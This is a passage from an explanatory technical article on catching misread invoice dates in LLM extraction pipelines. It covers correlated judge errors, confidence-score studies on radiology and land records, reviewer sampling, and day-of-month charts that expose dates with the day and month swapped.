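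A second model can make the same default assumption as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judging models. The standard formula for correlated votes gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5, so the ten judges provided about as much information as three or four independent ones. A judge is more useful if it doesn't see the first model's date, and if it has to name the date order and quote the text that proves it.

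A program can flag ambiguous dates from the digits alone, without a model. These make up 36% of all dates, which is too many to review, but the pipeline can send only those with an empty evidence field to a human reviewer.

Confidence scores can also work less well in some languages. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) tested a score based on the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. For four of five models, the score was worse at spotting errors in Chinese than in English, but this decline was not visible in the pooled results. A threshold that works for English invoices therefore needs a separate test on Chinese ones.

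### Three studies of flagged outputs

Three studies from 2026 show what confidence scores catch in practice, though none tested convention errors. In March, Goh and Mueller (2026) presented CONSTRUCT, a scoring method from their company, Cleanlab, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. In November, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) tested scores on heart scan reports in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, and Munim and colleagues published their study of land records.

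| Study | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Share flagged for closer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and Mueller | Ranked outputs by risk, with no cut-off | No count without a cut-off | No fixed share |
| Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues | 69 of 110 wrong values | 41 | About 50% of values |
| Munim and colleagues, index pages | 97.2% of wrong pages | 19 pages | 47.2% of pages |

CONSTRUCT sends the document and the extracted values to a checking model, GPT-4.1-mini, five times with different instructions, and averages the scores. Goh and Mueller tested it on the outputs of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026. It ranked errors better than token probabilities or an ordinary judging model on all four datasets. The providers of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not release token probabilities, so that method could not be used for those two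 models.

The method still gave a fairly high score, 0.75, to the wrong value "NE Northeast" where the answer key had "Northeast". The paper describes teams that handle only 1–5% of cases by hand, but on its datasets every model made an error in at least 23% of documents, so reviewing 5% would have missed most of the faulty ones. The dates in the paper's printed examples, such as "February 12, 2024" and 16-8-2025, have only one reading. One error the method catches is 31 February, which any date check would reject.

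Goh and Mueller built new datasets because they found many wrong reference answers in existing ones. One answer key listed 18/01/1960 as a date of birth, although the text gave it as the date of an examination. Another listed a course number, 40567, as a ZIP code. In a collection of leases, the reference answer for the end of a five-year lease from 1 January 2009 was 31 December 2014, although the lease's registration certificate gave 2013, which fits the five years. A model that answered correctly would be marked wrong on all three, and a confidence score that rated its answers highly would look less reliable than it was.

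The radiology study used Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, to extract how narrow each heart artery was, on a six-step scale. Its confidence score was the gap in probability between the model's two most likely tokens at its least certain point. Flagging the less certain half of the values caught 63% of the errors, compared with about 50% expected from flagging half at random. The score's AUC was only 0.58 on its own, but adding it to facts about the patient, such as disease severity and calcium in the arteries, raised their AUC from 0.805 to 0.862.

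The researchers also looked at 42 arteries for which the scan report disagreed with a later, more reliable examination. The model had extracted 38 of them correctly, so those disagreements came from the medical findings, whose accuracy an extraction score does not measure.

The land record system did much better. Its model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained on these registers, scored 95% on index pages, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. A page gets a quick check if every token in every field has a probability of at least 0.99, and a full review otherwise. Of the 2,702 pages that qualified for a quick check, 99.3% were completely right. A second person approves every record. On the longer ownership records, the owners' details almost never reached 0.99, so nearly all of them needed a full review.

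The accuracy of the quick-check pages varied by village and was below 99% in 5 of the 15. A lower threshold that achieved 99% accuracy in one group of villages achieved 98.7% in another. Munim and colleagues suggest starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit, and the same advice makes sense for a new country.

Most errors in the land records were misread Bengali digits. When a digit could be a 1 or a 9, a model may split its probability between them, which lowers the confidence score. But a model that reads dates month-first won't split its probability this way on 03/04/2026, so the score won't fall. The good results in Bangladesh therefore give little reason to expect the score to catch dates with the day and month swapped.

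Reviewers who see only values with low confidence scores will miss misreadings that scored high. They should also receive a random sample of accepted values from each country, with the original page. Lonkar advises recording whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed a correct value or passed on an unresolved case. Adding some invoices with dates known to be wrong would show how often reviewers approve values without checking them, which Munim and colleagues did not measure.

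### Watching the stored dates

Some faults are easier to see in a month of records than in a single record. Suppose a company receives one Italian invoice for each day of April, and the pipeline reads dates month first unless that is impossible. It stores 01/04/2026 as 4 January, 02/04/2026 as 4 February, and so on to 12/04/2026, which becomes 4 December. Of these 12 dates, only 4 April is correct, because it reads the same either way. The other 18 dates in the month are stored correctly. A chart of invoices by day of the month would reveal the fault, because 12 of the 30 would fall on the 4th when only one should.

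The misread dates are also spread across the year, and some fall after the day the invoice arrived. The table is based on the assumption that invoices arrive within a few days of issue.

| Month of the invoices | Dates wrong | Dates stored on one day number | Wrong dates that lie in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 11 of 31 | 12 on the 1st | 11 |
| April | 11 of 30 | 12 on the 4th | 8 |
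| July | 11 of 31 | 12 on the 7th | 5 |
| December | 11 of 31 | 12 on the 12th | 0 |

A rule that rejects future issue dates would therefore catch every misread date in January but none in December, when the misread dates all look like late invoices. The spike appears in both months.

The chart has to group invoices by the month in which they arrived, because the spike vanishes over a whole year. Swapping the day and month only rearranges the 144 dates on which both numbers are 12 or less, so if invoices arrive evenly through the year, each day number keeps the same total.

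Misread dates can also go unnoticed when a country sends few of the invoices. If 50 of 1,000 April invoices are Italian and only those are misread, about 52 dates fall on the 4th instead of 33, which is noticeable. With 5 Italian invoices among 100, about five dates fall on the 4th instead of three, which could easily be chance. Charting each country separately helps with the 50 Italian invoices, since 20 of their dates would fall on the 4th, but five invoices are too few for any chart to reveal the error.

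Many companies date their invoices on the 1st, which could mask the January spike caused by swapping days and months, and a large supplier that always bills on the 4th would set off a false alarm in April. The spike also doesn't show whether the pipeline read day-first dates as month-first or American dates as day-first, because the 4 for April becomes the day in both cases. A chart of day numbers can't detect wrong years, amounts or units either.

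When the alarm is real, the raw strings make the repair much easier. A program can select the Italian records whose order field is month_first and convert the dates again without rerunning the model. If the database contains only converted dates such as 2026-03-04, someone has to open the invoices one by one to find out which dates are wrong.
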